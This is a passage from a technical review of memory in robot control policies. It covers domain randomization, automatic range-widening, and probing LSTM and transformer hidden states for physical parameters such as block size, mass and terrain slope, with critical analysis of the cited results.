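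Their critic received exact joint angles and object velocities, which the real hand could not measure reliably. Unlike Peng and colleagues' critic, it was not given masses or friction coefficients, so the policy learned whatever its memory held about the block without that help.

On the real hand, the LSTM policy averaged 18.8 rotations over ten trials, with a median of 13. A policy without memory, trained with an LSTM critic, averaged 4.7, with a median of 3.5, and often got stuck until its time ran out. Training it with a critic that also lacked an LSTM gave nearly the same average, 4.6. Results varied widely between trials. The LSTM policy's ten results were 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1, and the memoryless policy's best result was 15.

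The bigger problem with this comparison is that the hand kept changing. It broke often, each repair changed it a little, and Andrychowicz and colleagues collected the results for the different networks at different times. In 2019 the same team modified the hand and the simulator, then ran the 2018 policy, unchanged, on the modified hand. It averaged 4.0 rotations instead of 18.8. So a change of hardware alone can apparently reduce performance by as much as the whole difference between the LSTM and the memoryless policy.

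Andrychowicz and colleagues report that, in simulation, the LSTM policy outperformed the memoryless ones when all the randomization was on. With no randomization, both kinds reached the same performance in the same time. Memory helped only when the simulation was randomized, as the theory of partially observable problems would suggest. However, they trained only once per condition, and the randomization included sensor noise and dropped motion-capture readings as well as physics. The LSTM's memory could therefore have helped by smoothing noisy readings, without identifying anything about the block.

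Andrychowicz and colleagues ran a cleaner real-world test of the randomization itself. They trained policies with different groups of variation removed and alternated their trials on the same hand. The mean number of consecutive successful rotations fell from 18.8 to 1.1 without any randomization and to 3.5 without the physics randomization. Removing only the sensor noise lowered it to 15.1, a much smaller effect than Peng and colleagues saw. Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed this to their very precise motion-capture system. Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization and about 100 years with it.

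### Ranges that widen by themselves

The designers had chosen those randomization ranges by hand, over months of trial and error. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) replaced the hand-tuning with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens the ranges as the policy improves.

Each randomized parameter $i$ has a lower bound $\phi_i^L$ and an upper bound $\phi_i^H$. At the start both equal a value calibrated on the real robot, so training begins in a single world. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

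1. About half the time, it draws every parameter from its current range and uses the episode for ordinary training.
2. The rest of the time, it picks one parameter at random, sets it exactly at its lower or upper bound, draws the others as usual and counts how many goals the policy reaches.
3. When it has 240 such counts for one bound, it averages them. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the bound outwards by 0.02. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the bound inwards by the same amount. In between, the bound stays put.
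4. It clears the counts for that bound and carries on.

The policy thus always trains on worlds near the limit of what it can handle. To compare the breadth of different training distributions, Akkaya and colleagues compute the average entropy per parameter, in units called nats:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the width of every range raises this figure by $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The widths are in the algorithm's own units, which a formula converts into physical ones. For the size of the cube, for example, one unit is a change of about 16%.

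In proposing ADR, Akkaya and colleagues hypothesize that a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for every world if there are enough worlds, so a policy with memory will instead learn a procedure for adjusting to whichever world it is in. But such a network might also settle on one compromise for all worlds. Wider parameter ranges do make a compromise perform worse, at least for parameters that change which action is best.

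They tested the method on the block and then on a Rubik's cube. A standard solving program chose the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out, by rotating the top face or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. Each trial started from a solved cube, and the policy had to apply one fixed scramble, which is as hard to perform as a solution. The full sequence takes 43 moves, and each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

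| Training | Block: entropy | Block: mean rotations | Cube: entropy | Cube: mean moves | Cube: full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, about 2 weeks | at most −0.348 | 2.7 | at most −0.569 | 1.8 | 0% |
| ADR, about 2 weeks | 0.126 | 13.3 | −0.084 | 3.8 | 0% |
| ADR, months, larger scale (XL) | 0.305 | 16.0 | 0.467 | 17.8 | 10% |
| ADR, months, larger scale (XXL) | 0.393 | 32.0 | 0.479 | 26.8 | 20% |

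The 20% is two trials out of ten. In a third trial, the hand stopped at 42 moves, one short. The best policy performed at least half of the sequence in six trials. These cube results all came from a cube with built-in sensors that measured its face angles. When the system also had to estimate those angles from camera images, the best policy averaged 12.8 moves and never finished the sequence.

The fairest comparison is between the top two rows, because those runs had the same training time, network and settings. On the block, the policy with hand-chosen ranges did as well as the ADR policy in simulation (42.5 rotations against 40.5) but much worse on the real hand (2.7 against 13.3). However, the simulated test used the hand-chosen ranges, which favored the policy trained on them. Those ranges also dated from 2018, and nobody had retuned them for the modified hand. The results of the long-running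 policies are harder to interpret because those policies had both wider ranges and far more training. On the cube, the last two rows have almost the same entropy but rather different scores, so the breadth of the ranges alone does not explain the gain. With ten trials each, some of the gain may be due to chance.

Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the gradual widening matters or only the final ranges do. They trained new policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at the values ADR had reached at four stages. In simulation, the policy whose ranges grew improved much faster than all four, and wider fixed ranges took longer to train on. They suspect that a policy trained from scratch in sufficiently varied environments would never learn, because it would succeed too rarely to get a useful signal.

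The reward in this work has no term for the physics. The critic saw the exact positions and velocities of everything in the simulation, but its listed inputs do not include friction or mass. The best policies also learned by copying earlier ones. To change the network's design without starting again, the team trained each new network to copy the previous one's actions and value estimates, then continued with reinforcement learning. The previous network had had the same kind of training, so copying it passed on no measurements of the physics, but could well have passed on learned ways of adapting. Akkaya and colleagues report clear signs of adaptation from probing the hidden state and from erasing it partway through a trial.

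### The same method on a cheaper hand

The OpenAI work was hard for other groups to repeat. The block policies alone took 32 graphics cards and 400 servers, and the cube policy trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) repeated the block task with eight graphics cards, three ordinary cameras and the four-fingered Allegro Hand, which costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow Hand. Training its best policies took two and a half days.

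Their policy is again an LSTM. Its reward has a term for turning the cube towards the target, a term for keeping it in the hand, three penalties for large or jerky movements and a bonus for reaching the target. No term rewards estimating the physics, but the critic received 265 numbers, including the object's size, mass and friction and 78 randomization parameters, while the policy received 50. In this respect the design is closer to the one Peng and colleagues used for their puck than to the one OpenAI used for its cube.

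Handa and colleagues backpropagated through only 16 steps of the LSTM, about half a second, although the hidden state persists beyond that. Training can therefore reinforce retaining a quantity that is useful within half a second, and the LSTM may then retain it for much longer. But training does not directly reinforce retaining an observation that only becomes useful ten seconds later.

Handa and colleagues adapted ADR to run inside thousands of parallel simulations, 40% of which tested the edges of the ranges. The lower threshold was 5 successes instead of 10, and each parameter had its own step size. Over training, the range of the multiplier on the object's friction widened from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.60. The ranges for delays and noise also widened greatly. For instance, the maximum chance of an action arriving late rose from 5% to 31% per step. Mass and size kept their original ranges because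 the simulator could not change them during a run, so ADR never made the policy cope with increasingly unfamiliar weights or sizes.

The real-world tests were repeated on different days, with ten trials each time, to allow for day-to-day changes in the hardware. The best ADR policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successive rotations, and the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. Every ADR session beat every session with hand-chosen ranges, which is stronger evidence than any single comparison. One ADR trial reached 112 rotations. The policy with hand-chosen ranges sometimes got stuck holding the cube in one position, while the ADR policy usually recovered. Both policies used an LSTM, so the comparison does not measure how much the memory contributed.

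Handa and colleagues list several problems they noticed but did not test rigorously. ADR widens each range separately and ignores how the parameters interact, so the result can depend on the order in which the ranges grow, and the policy may improve on one parameter at the expense of another. Policies trained with identical ranges but different random seeds also behaved quite differently on the real hand. Handa and colleagues suspect that many policies perform alike in simulation but differently in reality. If so, real-world comparisons that use a single trained policy of each kind, as many in this field do, may partly reflect differences between seeds.

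### Longer memories and unfamiliar bodies

An LSTM rewrites its hidden state at every step, so an old observation survives only if each update preserves it. A transformer instead keeps a record of past steps and retrieves information from it. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) used a transformer to control walking and wheeled robots that were not included in its training.

Liu and colleagues generated random two-legged and four-legged robots, some with wheels, and randomized their joints, masses and motor settings. The policy receives no description of the robot it controls and has to infer its properties from the way it moves. Most walking controllers use only the last few hundred milliseconds of history, which Liu and colleagues consider enough for a single known robot but far too little for identifying an unknown one.

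They also changed what the policy earns reward for. As in *RL²*, the memory carries over between attempts, here up to $K$ trials on the same robot, and the training objective adds up their returns:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_1 + \gamma^{H_1} G_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H_{k-1}} G_k\right]$$

where $k$ is the number of trials in this episode, $G_i$ is the discounted return of trial $i$ on its own, and $H_i$ is the number of steps in the first $i$ trials. A fall in the first trial still costs reward, but what it reveals about the robot can earn reward in the trials that follow. In the version they finally trained, the policy gets a random amount of practice time, during which it can fall and restart as often as it likes, and then one last trial.

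The same transformer produces the actions and the value estimate. The reward encourages following a requested velocity and penalizes high torque, jerky motion and movements that could damage the hardware. Adaptation therefore increases the reward only when it improves the walking, although the practice time gives it more opportunity to do so than a single short episode would.

The network splits the past into segments because using the full history at every step would be too slow for a controller that acts fifty times a second. While processing one segment, it also uses a stored summary of the one before. Each layer reaches one segment further back, so six layers with segments of 128 steps can draw on up to 896 steps, about 18 seconds. As in Handa and colleagues' LSTM, gradients do not flow back into the stored summary.

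Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten models of real robots that were not in the training set, with 1,000 randomized environments for each. The score is the distance covered towards a goal, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Mean over ten robots | TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
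| Transformer given the body's geometry, memory of 64 steps | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| GRU trained in the same way as LocoFormer | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Transformer trained on that robot alone | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The policy that was given the body's geometry but could remember only about a second did worse than the policy that had to infer the body using a long memory. The gap was modest on most of the robots and very large on TRON1. The gain from five seconds of practice on TRON1 is the most direct sign of adaptation in the table. The weights don't change during practice, so if the scored run starts afresh, as each trial does in training, the improvement must come from the memory.

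A GRU is a recurrent unit similar to an LSTM but somewhat simpler, so its score of 0.37 appears to be evidence against the kind of memory that Peng and colleagues and OpenAI relied on. But it is only one baseline, and researchers seldom tune a baseline as much as the method they compare it with. OpenAI's LSTM did handle very wide randomization ranges after months of training. Still, the GRU did far better on the wheeled Go2-W (0.74) than on four of the five two-legged robots (0.09 or less), which suggests that it learned something that works for robots that balance easily and fails on the rest.

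Liu and colleagues then doubled the randomization ranges used in training and measured how long randomly generated robots stayed upright on rough ground during six-second runs. For every body type, survival improved with more practice time. They also ran the policy on real Unitree robots, including a four-legged one made to stand on its rear legs. With one knee locked, which never happened in training, the four-legged robot walked on its other three legs. When they locked the wheels of a wheeled robot partway through a run, it switched to stepping.

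A policy that only reacts to its sensors might manage some of this, because a locked wheel shows up at once in the joint readings. Liu and colleagues also observed that the robot falls in early trials and does better in later ones, which is harder to explain this way because the robot, the weights and the task stay the same and only the contents of the memory change.

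## Reading physical parameters from the hidden state

A policy's memory is a list of numbers with no labels such as "mass" or "friction". To look for information about the physics in it, researchers train a probe, a separate and much smaller model that predicts a physical quantity from the list.

### How a probe works

Building one takes four steps:

1. Freeze the policy, so that its weights no longer change.
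2. Run it in many simulated worlds, drawing the quantity of interest afresh for each. At a chosen moment, save the hidden state together with the true value, which the simulator supplies.
3. Train the probe on some of these pairs to predict the value from the hidden state.
4. Score the probe on worlds it did not train on.

Training the probe does not change the policy, because no training signal flows back into it. The probe's training and test data need to come from different worlds. A hidden state changes little in a tenth of a second, so a probe trained and tested on neighbouring moments of the same episode can score well just by recognising the episode.

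The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $z$ by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant $b$, giving $\hat p = w^\top z + b$. A common way to fit it is ridge regression, which penalizes large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise. A small neural network is a more flexible probe.

If the question has two answers, such as whether the block is larger or smaller than average, the score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gets 50% as long as both answers are equally common. For a numerical prediction the usual score is

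$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \hat p_i)^2}{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the true value in test case $i$, $\hat p_i$ the prediction and $\bar p$ the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

### The block and the Rubik's cube

In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues reported an early result from OpenAI's robot hand. After 5 seconds of simulated handling of a block, the LSTM's hidden state predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. The reward had no term for the block's size, and the critic did not receive the size as an input.

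The 80% is better than it looks, because the size varied by at most 5% in either direction and many blocks were within a per cent or two of the average. One way to judge it is to ask how precise a direct measurement would have to be to do as well. Suppose the sizes are spread evenly up to $W$ on either side of the average, and the measurement has a random, bell-shaped error with standard deviation $s$. The answer is wrong only if the error outweighs the block's true distance $x$ from the average, so

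$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{W}\int_0^W \Phi\!\left(-\frac{x}{s}\right)dx$$

where $\Phi(-x/s)$ is the probability of an error larger than $x$ in the wrong direction. With $W = 5\%$, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to an error $s$ of about 2.6% of the block's size.

Akkaya and colleagues made a much fuller study in 2019, on both the block policies and the Rubik's cube policies. An LSTM's memory consists of two lists of equal length. The gates protect the cell state $c$, which can carry a number over many steps, while the hidden state in the narrow sense, $h$, is what the LSTM passes on at each step. Akkaya and colleagues added the two lists and gave the sum to a network with one hidden layer of 64 units:

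$$f_p(z) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(v^\top \max(0,\, Az + b) + d\right), \qquad z = h + c$$

The probe outputs the probability that parameter $p$ is above its average. Adding the lists can lose information, since 3 and −1 have the same sum as 1 and 1, so the probe may underestimate how much information the memory holds.

A separate probe was trained for each parameter and tested in new environments with newly drawn values. These values came from the ranges reached at the end of automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens the ranges as the policy improves.

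| Parameter | Block: lowest to highest | Block: listed average | Rubik's cube: lowest to highest | Rubik's cube: listed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 23 to 179 g | 78 g | 36 to 158 g | 90.2 g |
| Size | 46 to 64 mm | 55 mm | 49 to 66 mm | 57 mm |
| Gravity | 6 to 14 m/s² | 9.8 m/s² | 6 to 14 m/s² | 9.8 m/s² |
| Time step | 50 to 150 ms | 100 ms | 50 to 130 ms | 90 ms |

To follow the memory over time, they collected hidden states at steps 1, 30, 60 and 120 (about 0.1, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 seconds, at 0.08 seconds per step). At the first step, the probes did little better than guessing. Accuracy then rose quickly, passing 80% for some parameters. The probes for cube size were more accurate than those for cube mass throughout, reaching over 80% compared with 50–60%.

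The probe's poor initial predictions show that the policy gained information about the cube's size only as the hand handled the cube, not from the starting position. Akkaya and colleagues call the result strong evidence of learning at test time, because training never gave the policy the parameters' values.

The mass figures are even weaker than they appear, because the listed average is not the midpoint of the range. If the masses are spread evenly over the range, as Akkaya and colleagues describe, about 65% of the blocks and 56% of the Rubik's cubes are heavier than the listed average. Unless the researchers balanced the two answers in their data, a probe that always answered "heavier" would match or beat 50–60% without using the hidden state. Akkaya and colleagues also found more information about mass in the block policy than in the Rubik's cube policy, and suggested that mass matters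 more to a policy that tosses the block. The higher baseline for the block could account for some of that difference.

### How many bits

A two-way answer reveals little about precision. Akkaya and colleagues therefore built a second probe for cube size that divided the range into eight equal bins, each a little over 2 mm wide, and returned a probability $q_k$ for each bin. They measured the spread of these probabilities by their entropy,

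$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{8} q_k \log_2 q_k$$

which is 3 bits if all eight bins are equally likely and 0 if the probe is certain. Averaged over test worlds, the entropy fell from about 3 bits to about 2 and then stopped falling. They put the gain at about 0.9 bits in under 5 seconds. Two bits correspond to four equally likely bins, so after several seconds of handling, the probe's uncertainty still covered about half the original range, or 9 mm. This is a coarse reading of a cube 55 mm wide.

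Entropy measures the probe's confidence, and a confident probe can be wrong. The 0.9 bits equals the information in the memory only if the probe's probabilities are accurate, so that bins given a 30% chance turn out to be right 30% of the time. There is a reason to doubt this for part of the curve. Akkaya and colleagues trained the eight-bin probe only on hidden states from 4.8 seconds and then applied it to other moments, where the hidden states may look different. A safer measure is the probe's average penalty on the correct bin $k^*$, which gives a lower bound on the information $I$ that the memory holds about the size:

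$$I \;\geq\; 3 - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q_{k^*}\right]$$

Confidently wrong predictions incur a large penalty, so they cannot inflate the 0.9-bit figure. As a rough check, 80% accuracy on the balanced two-way question guarantees at least 0.28 bits, by a standard inequality from information theory. This is consistent with 0.9 bits but too low to confirm it.

Akkaya and colleagues interpret the levelling off at 2 bits as a sign that the policy stores only what it needs to act optimally. Alternatively, the movements may stop yielding new evidence about size, or the memory may hold finer information that this probe, with its 64 units and training data from a single moment, does not extract. If a probe of the raw record of the same episodes also levelled off at 2 bits, the limit would probably lie in the evidence rather than the memory.

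### Does wider randomization leave more in memory?

If memory is useful because the physics varies, policies trained on wider ranges should hold more information about the physics. Akkaya and colleagues tested this by predicting cube size from the hidden states of four block policies at 4.8 seconds. The entropy in this table is the ADR work's measure of randomization breadth, not the entropy of the probe's output.

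| Policy | Training time | Randomization entropy (nats per parameter) | Probe accuracy (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.64 days | −0.881 | 0.68 ± 0.021 |
| Medium | 4.37 days | −0.135 | 0.75 ± 0.027 |
| Large | 13.76 days | 0.126 | 0.79 ± 0.022 |
| XL | months, at larger scale | 0.305 | 0.83 ± 0.014 |

The 15-point difference between the smallest and the largest is well beyond the measurement error, though neighbouring policies are hard to tell apart. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the information in the hidden state is strongly correlated with the breadth of the randomization. The correlation is real, but training time and skill also increase down the table, because ADR widens the ranges only when the policy succeeds. Training time could matter by itself, since a network that trains for months has more opportunity to make its memory useful. Skill could also matter,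 because a hand that turns the block fluently touches it in more ways in 4.8 seconds than one that fumbles, which provides more evidence about the block's size.

The test itself offers a simpler explanation. Large blocks are easier to tell from small ones when their sizes differ more. The entropy gap between the Small and XL policies means that the average range was about 3.3 times as wide for XL. If Akkaya and colleagues probed each policy over its own final range, accuracy would increase somewhat for this reason alone. According to the formula for a noisy measurement, making the range 2.4 times as wide raises accuracy from 68% to 83% even if the measurement doesn't improve.

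The 80% accuracy in the 2018 result came from sizes within 5% of the average, which corresponds to a measurement error of about 2.6%. The 2019 range for the block was wider, about 16% either way, and an accuracy of 83% over that range corresponds to an error of about 7%. On these figures, the older policy's reading was more precise even though its narrower range gave it a lower score, but the two studies may not have used the same kind of probe.

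Probing all four policies in the same set of worlds would remove this problem, and reporting the error in millimetres would make results comparable across studies. Separating the effect of breadth from that of training time takes more work. Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges to study learning speed, and probing such policies after equal training would be a fairer test of whether breadth itself matters.

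### What a good score can hide

A nonlinear probe may compute a quantity that the network never computes. For example, the controller with one step of memory from Fujinami and colleagues uses the current and previous values of $x$. Once the system settles, these values have the same sign if $a = 1.1$ and opposite signs if $a = -1.1$. A small neural network given the two values would identify $a$ almost every time by checking whether their signs agree, but the controller never makes this check. A linear regression on the same values would explain none of the variation in $a$, as long as $x$ is equally likely to start positive or negative.

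A flexible probe tests whether the information is present in any form, while a linear probe tests whether a weighted sum can extract it. The next layer of the policy also computes weighted sums before its nonlinear step. Akkaya and colleagues' 64-unit probe is flexible, so their results show that the memory contains evidence about cube size, but not that the network has turned that evidence into something like an estimate. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

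A probe may also be able to read a parameter only because the parameter alters the robot's motion. OpenAI's policies receive the positions of the fingertips and of the cube. When the fingers close on a larger cube, the fingertips are further from its centre, so a single observation made during a firm grip gives some indication of size. If the hidden state only copies the latest observation, a probe will find the size there even though the network has stored nothing about it from earlier steps. A single observation of the grip does not reveal mass in this way. The gap between the size and mass probes may therefore reflect how visible each quantity is in the observations, as well as how much each matters to the task, which is the explanation Akkaya and colleagues favour.

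A network computes its hidden state from the observations and actions so far, so the state cannot contain more information about the physics than they do. Memory can keep the relevant information after the evidence has passed and put it in a convenient form. Testing for either requires a baseline for the probe's score.

Researchers can compare a probe's score on the trained policy with its score on an untrained network of the same size. The untrained network cannot turn a block, but researchers can feed it the trained policy's recorded observations and actions and probe the resulting hidden states. Mikulik and colleagues demonstrated the need for this control when they found that the memories of random networks often represented the optimal statistics about as well as those of trained networks. Only the amount by which the trained policy's score exceeds the untrained network's is evidence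 that training put the information there.

Li and colleagues used a control of this type when they tested whether similar behaviours in mazes and video games produce similar loops in the hidden state. They compared the loops using canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each data set, along which the two sets are most strongly correlated. In the trained networks, all ten of the strongest correlations were above 0.7. In a random network constrained to produce the same action sequences, the correlations fell sharply after the first three. Strong correlations in the first three pairs alone would therefore not have been evidence of an effect of training. The study is more useful here for its method than for its answer, because its targets were behaviours such as paths through a maze, not physical parameters.

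Another comparison is with probes on the raw observations. A probe on the latest observation measures what is visible at that instant, and a probe on the whole record so far measures what an ideal memory could hold. If a probe on the hidden state beats the one on the latest observation by a clear margin, the network is retaining information from earlier observations. A stricter test probes the hidden state when the current observation no longer reveals the parameter. With Peng and colleagues' puck, that could be after the arm has lifted away and the puck is at rest. If the probe could still tell a heavy puck from a light one, the hidden state would have to be storing information about the puck's mass.

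Memoryless policies provide a third check. Anything a probe finds in their activations must come from the current observation. Researchers can also probe recordings of their movements during the task to see how clearly the physics shows in the motion of policies that cannot adapt. In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues had suitable policies, both with and without memory, but used them to compare performance.

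### Policies that never needed the parameter

Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, trained LSTM policies to make Cassie, a two-legged robot built by Agility Robotics, walk. They trained ten policies with 61 randomized physical parameters and ten with fixed physics. The randomization covered joint damping (up to 50% either way), limb masses (up to 30%) and the position of the pelvis's centre of mass. Neither the policy nor the critic received any of these values. On the real robot, all ten policies trained with randomization walked for at least 40 seconds, while only two of the other ten did.

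For each policy they probed, Siekmann and colleagues trained a neural network on 40,000 pairs of hidden states and true parameters and tested it on 10,000 more. For most parameters, the probes did no better on policies trained with randomization than on policies trained with fixed parameters. Training with fixed parameters gives a policy no incentive to distinguish one joint damping from another, yet the probes could still estimate parameters approximately from its hidden state. Siekmann and colleagues think this is because recurrent networks compress the recent past however they are trained, and the recent past contains information about the physics. If they had probed only the randomized policies, these estimates would have looked like a result of randomization.

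The exception was the front-to-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass. The mean error in predicting it from the hidden state was 1.77 mm for the policies trained with randomization and 2.99 mm for the others. Siekmann and colleagues had varied this parameter most aggressively, over a range of 31 cm, because they suspected that the simulator's value was wrong. They conclude that the policies had to track the position because no single way of walking could cover such a range, whereas the policies learned to tolerate variation in joint mass and damping.

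The conclusion is plausible for the centre of mass, but the probe results don't fully support it for joint mass and damping. Equal scores show that randomization added nothing the probes could read, but the memory could still contain the information. The errors are also puzzling because both are tiny relative to the 31 cm range, yet they are 30.8% and 62.4% of the true value. Percentage errors become very large when the true value is close to zero, which this range includes, so the comparison between the two kinds of policy is more reliable than either figure alone.

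Even that comparison has a weakness, because the two kinds of policy move differently. In Siekmann and colleagues' simulated tests, the LSTM policies trained on one set of physics fell within two seconds, on average, in four of ten test settings, while the policies trained with randomization kept walking in all ten. The probes may therefore have used data from stumbling in one case and from steady walking in the other. Feeding the same recorded walks to both networks would show whether the difference in probe results comes from the memory or the gait.

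### A sixteen-number memory

More recent work has used linear probes, which avoid some of these difficulties. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained a single network to fly quadrotors (drones with four propellers) of very different sizes and strengths. They trained 1,000 separate policies, each on one simulated quadrotor, and then trained a small recurrent network to imitate all of them. The network is not explicitly trained to estimate physical parameters, but it must match the actions of the policy trained for each quadrotor, and the right action depends on the physics. Training therefore pushes the network to identify the quadrotor more directly than a reward alone would.

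Eschmann and colleagues probed for the thrust-to-weight ratio, which is the propellers' maximum thrust divided by the quadrotor's weight. They flew 100 new episodes with each of the 1,000 simulated quadrotors, fit the probe on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.949 and a mean squared error of 0.047. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22, compared with a standard deviation of roughly 0.96 in the ratio itself. The estimate was roughly correct early in each flight and kept improving.

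This is the clearest reading in the literature covered here, for two reasons besides the high score. The probe is linear and has only 17 coefficients, so it could not have done much calculation of its own or memorised a thousand quadrotors. The policy's memory also consists of only 16 numbers, fewer than the 22 in a single observation, which leaves little room for storing the past wholesale as a large random network can. However, the policy had trained on those same quadrotors. Eschmann and colleagues also flew it successfully on others, but the score does not show how accurate the reading is for a quadrotor outside the training set.

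The thrust-to-weight ratio is also unusually easy to infer from the motion. Suppose the upward speed of a level quadrotor increases by 0.049 m/s in one control step of 10 milliseconds. Its acceleration is then 4.9 m/s², half that of gravity, so the propellers are producing thrust equal to 1.5 times its weight. If they are running at half their full thrust, the ratio is 3. This calculation ignores air resistance and motor delay. Comparing successive speeds with the last motor command therefore gives a policy with memory most of the information needed to estimate the ratio.

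Eschmann and colleagues think that the policy does something like this and relies too heavily on speed readings. Some of their real quadrotors bobbed up and down, and they reproduced this in simulation by delaying the speed reading by 10 to 30 milliseconds, which suggests that the information comes from those readings. It is still unclear how much the recurrent network adds. A linear probe on the last two or three observations and motor commands would be a good test, because the calculation involves a division that a linear probe can only approximate.

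The choice of probe target also matters. Eschmann and colleagues point out that the policy needs only the combinations of parameters that affect how the quadrotor responds, such as the ratio of thrust to weight or torque to inertia. A quadrotor with twice the mass and twice the thrust rises and falls in roughly the same way, so a probe for mass alone could fail on a policy that has identified everything relevant to flying.

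### Probes on a memory trained to reconstruct

In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed an LSTM policy whose training deliberately shaped its memory. The policy controls robots that climb stairs without cameras or other sensors that measure the ground ahead. During training, an additional network branch uses the policy's internal state to reconstruct the body's speed, the noise-free sensor readings and a height map of the surrounding ground at the next time step. Both the reconstruction errors and the reward signal change the LSTM's weights. After training, the designers remove the branch, and the policy acts from its own memory.

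Because of this training, finding the terrain in the memory is no evidence that it would have emerged unasked. The probes are still informative about what happens to the information afterwards. Pan and colleagues fitted ridge regressions to three successive layers of the humanoid's policy, the last of them immediately before the action, and tested them in environments that they had not used for fitting. They probed for the true quantities and also for the network's own reconstructions of them. For the last layer, the $R^2$ scores include these:

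| Quantity | True value | Network's own reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, sideways and vertical speed of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Rotation speed of the body | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Joint speeds | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Height map of the ground | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Slope of the ground ahead | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The reconstruction branch sends no direct training signal to the last two layers, so the high scores in the right-hand column mean that those layers keep information about the terrain without being forced to. Together, the two columns show that the policy retains its estimate of the terrain well, but that the estimate is only moderately accurate. A probe for the true terrain alone could not distinguish poor retention from an inaccurate estimate. Part of the gap between the columns is expected, because the reconstruction is computed from the policy's internal state and the true terrain is not.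 The reconstruction also smooths the sharp edges of stairs, which makes it easier to predict.

Pan and colleagues also tracked the reconstruction during the humanoid's first contact with a staircase, whose true slope was about 0.3 radians. At impact, the reconstructed slope was 0.175 radians and the height map was still nearly flat. After 0.42 seconds, the reconstructed slope had overshot to more than 0.5 radians. About a tenth of a second later, the height map showed a rising staircase. One second after impact, with the left foot on the first step, the reconstructed slope moved towards the true value. The memory needed several contacts to settle on the shape of the stairs, much as OpenAI's block policies needed several seconds of handling before a probe could read the block's size.

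The terrain changes as the robot walks, unlike a dynamics parameter that stays fixed for an episode. Pan and colleagues randomized friction, joint properties and limb masses, but did not probe for them. They also trained the same network on reward alone, without reconstruction, and it climbed less difficult terrain. The probe scores they report for the layers come from the network trained with reconstruction. Probing the reward-only network in the same way would measure how much its memory encodes about the terrain, or about friction and mass, without reconstruction training.

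## Tests of whether the policy uses what it stores

A probe can find information in a policy's memory that has no effect on what the robot does. Suppose a robot hand's memory consists of two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and its grip force depends only on $z_1$. If $z_2$ encodes the size of the block, a probe can recover the size perfectly, but changing $z_2$ would not change the grip force.

Real networks have plenty of room to store information that doesn't affect their actions. The last layer that Pan and colleagues probed in their stair-climbing humanoid holds 128 numbers, which the network turns into a much smaller set of motor commands. If it does so with a weight matrix $W$, any change $\delta$ to the layer that satisfies $W\delta = 0$ leaves every command unchanged, and many such changes exist because there are fewer commands than numbers. The slope of the stairs could be stored largely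 as one of these changes, even though a probe reads it well from this layer. Siekmann and colleagues' probes of policies trained on fixed physics also showed that useless information easily gets into a memory.

Researchers can directly test whether a policy uses its memory by changing the memory from $z$ to $z'$, keeping the observation $s$ the same, and comparing $\pi(s, z')$ with $\pi(s, z)$. If the policy is deterministic, any difference between the two actions comes from the memory.

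### Fifty flips of a Rubik's cube

In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues tested their Rubik's cube policy in simulation, asking it only to flip the whole cube. They timed each of the first 50 flips and averaged the times over 10,000 trials. In some runs, they disturbed the policy or the simulated world after the 10th and 30th flips. If the policy learns about its world as it goes, flips should get faster, slow down after a disturbance and then speed up again.

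Without a disturbance, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds, and the time settled at about 4 seconds. Failures were much more common in the early flips. Face rotations gave comparable results. On the real hand, the cube seemed more likely to fall early in a trial, and also after the hand had been stuck on one face rotation for a while. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy's memory did not yet hold information about the cube's dynamics in the early drops and had lost it in the drops after the hand got stuck, but they did not measure either effect.

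A simple average over all trials could show an improvement even if the policy learned nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flip takes 4 seconds in easy worlds and 8 seconds in hard ones, that the two are equally common, and that every hard trial ends in a dropped cube before the 20th flip. The average time per flip would fall from 6 seconds to 4 without any trial getting faster. Akkaya and colleagues therefore timed only the trials that reached 50 flips, so every average covers the same trials. This means their averages describe only worlds that the policy could cope with.

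This remedy does not work for failure rates, which have to include the trials that failed. Suppose half the trials are in hard worlds, where the chance of failing a flip is always 10%, and half are in easy worlds, where it is always 1%. The average failure rate is 5.5% at the first flip. By the 21st, most of the hard trials have ended, and the average among the remaining trials is about 2.2%. A gradual fall in failures is therefore weak evidence of learning.

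### Wiping the memory and changing the physics

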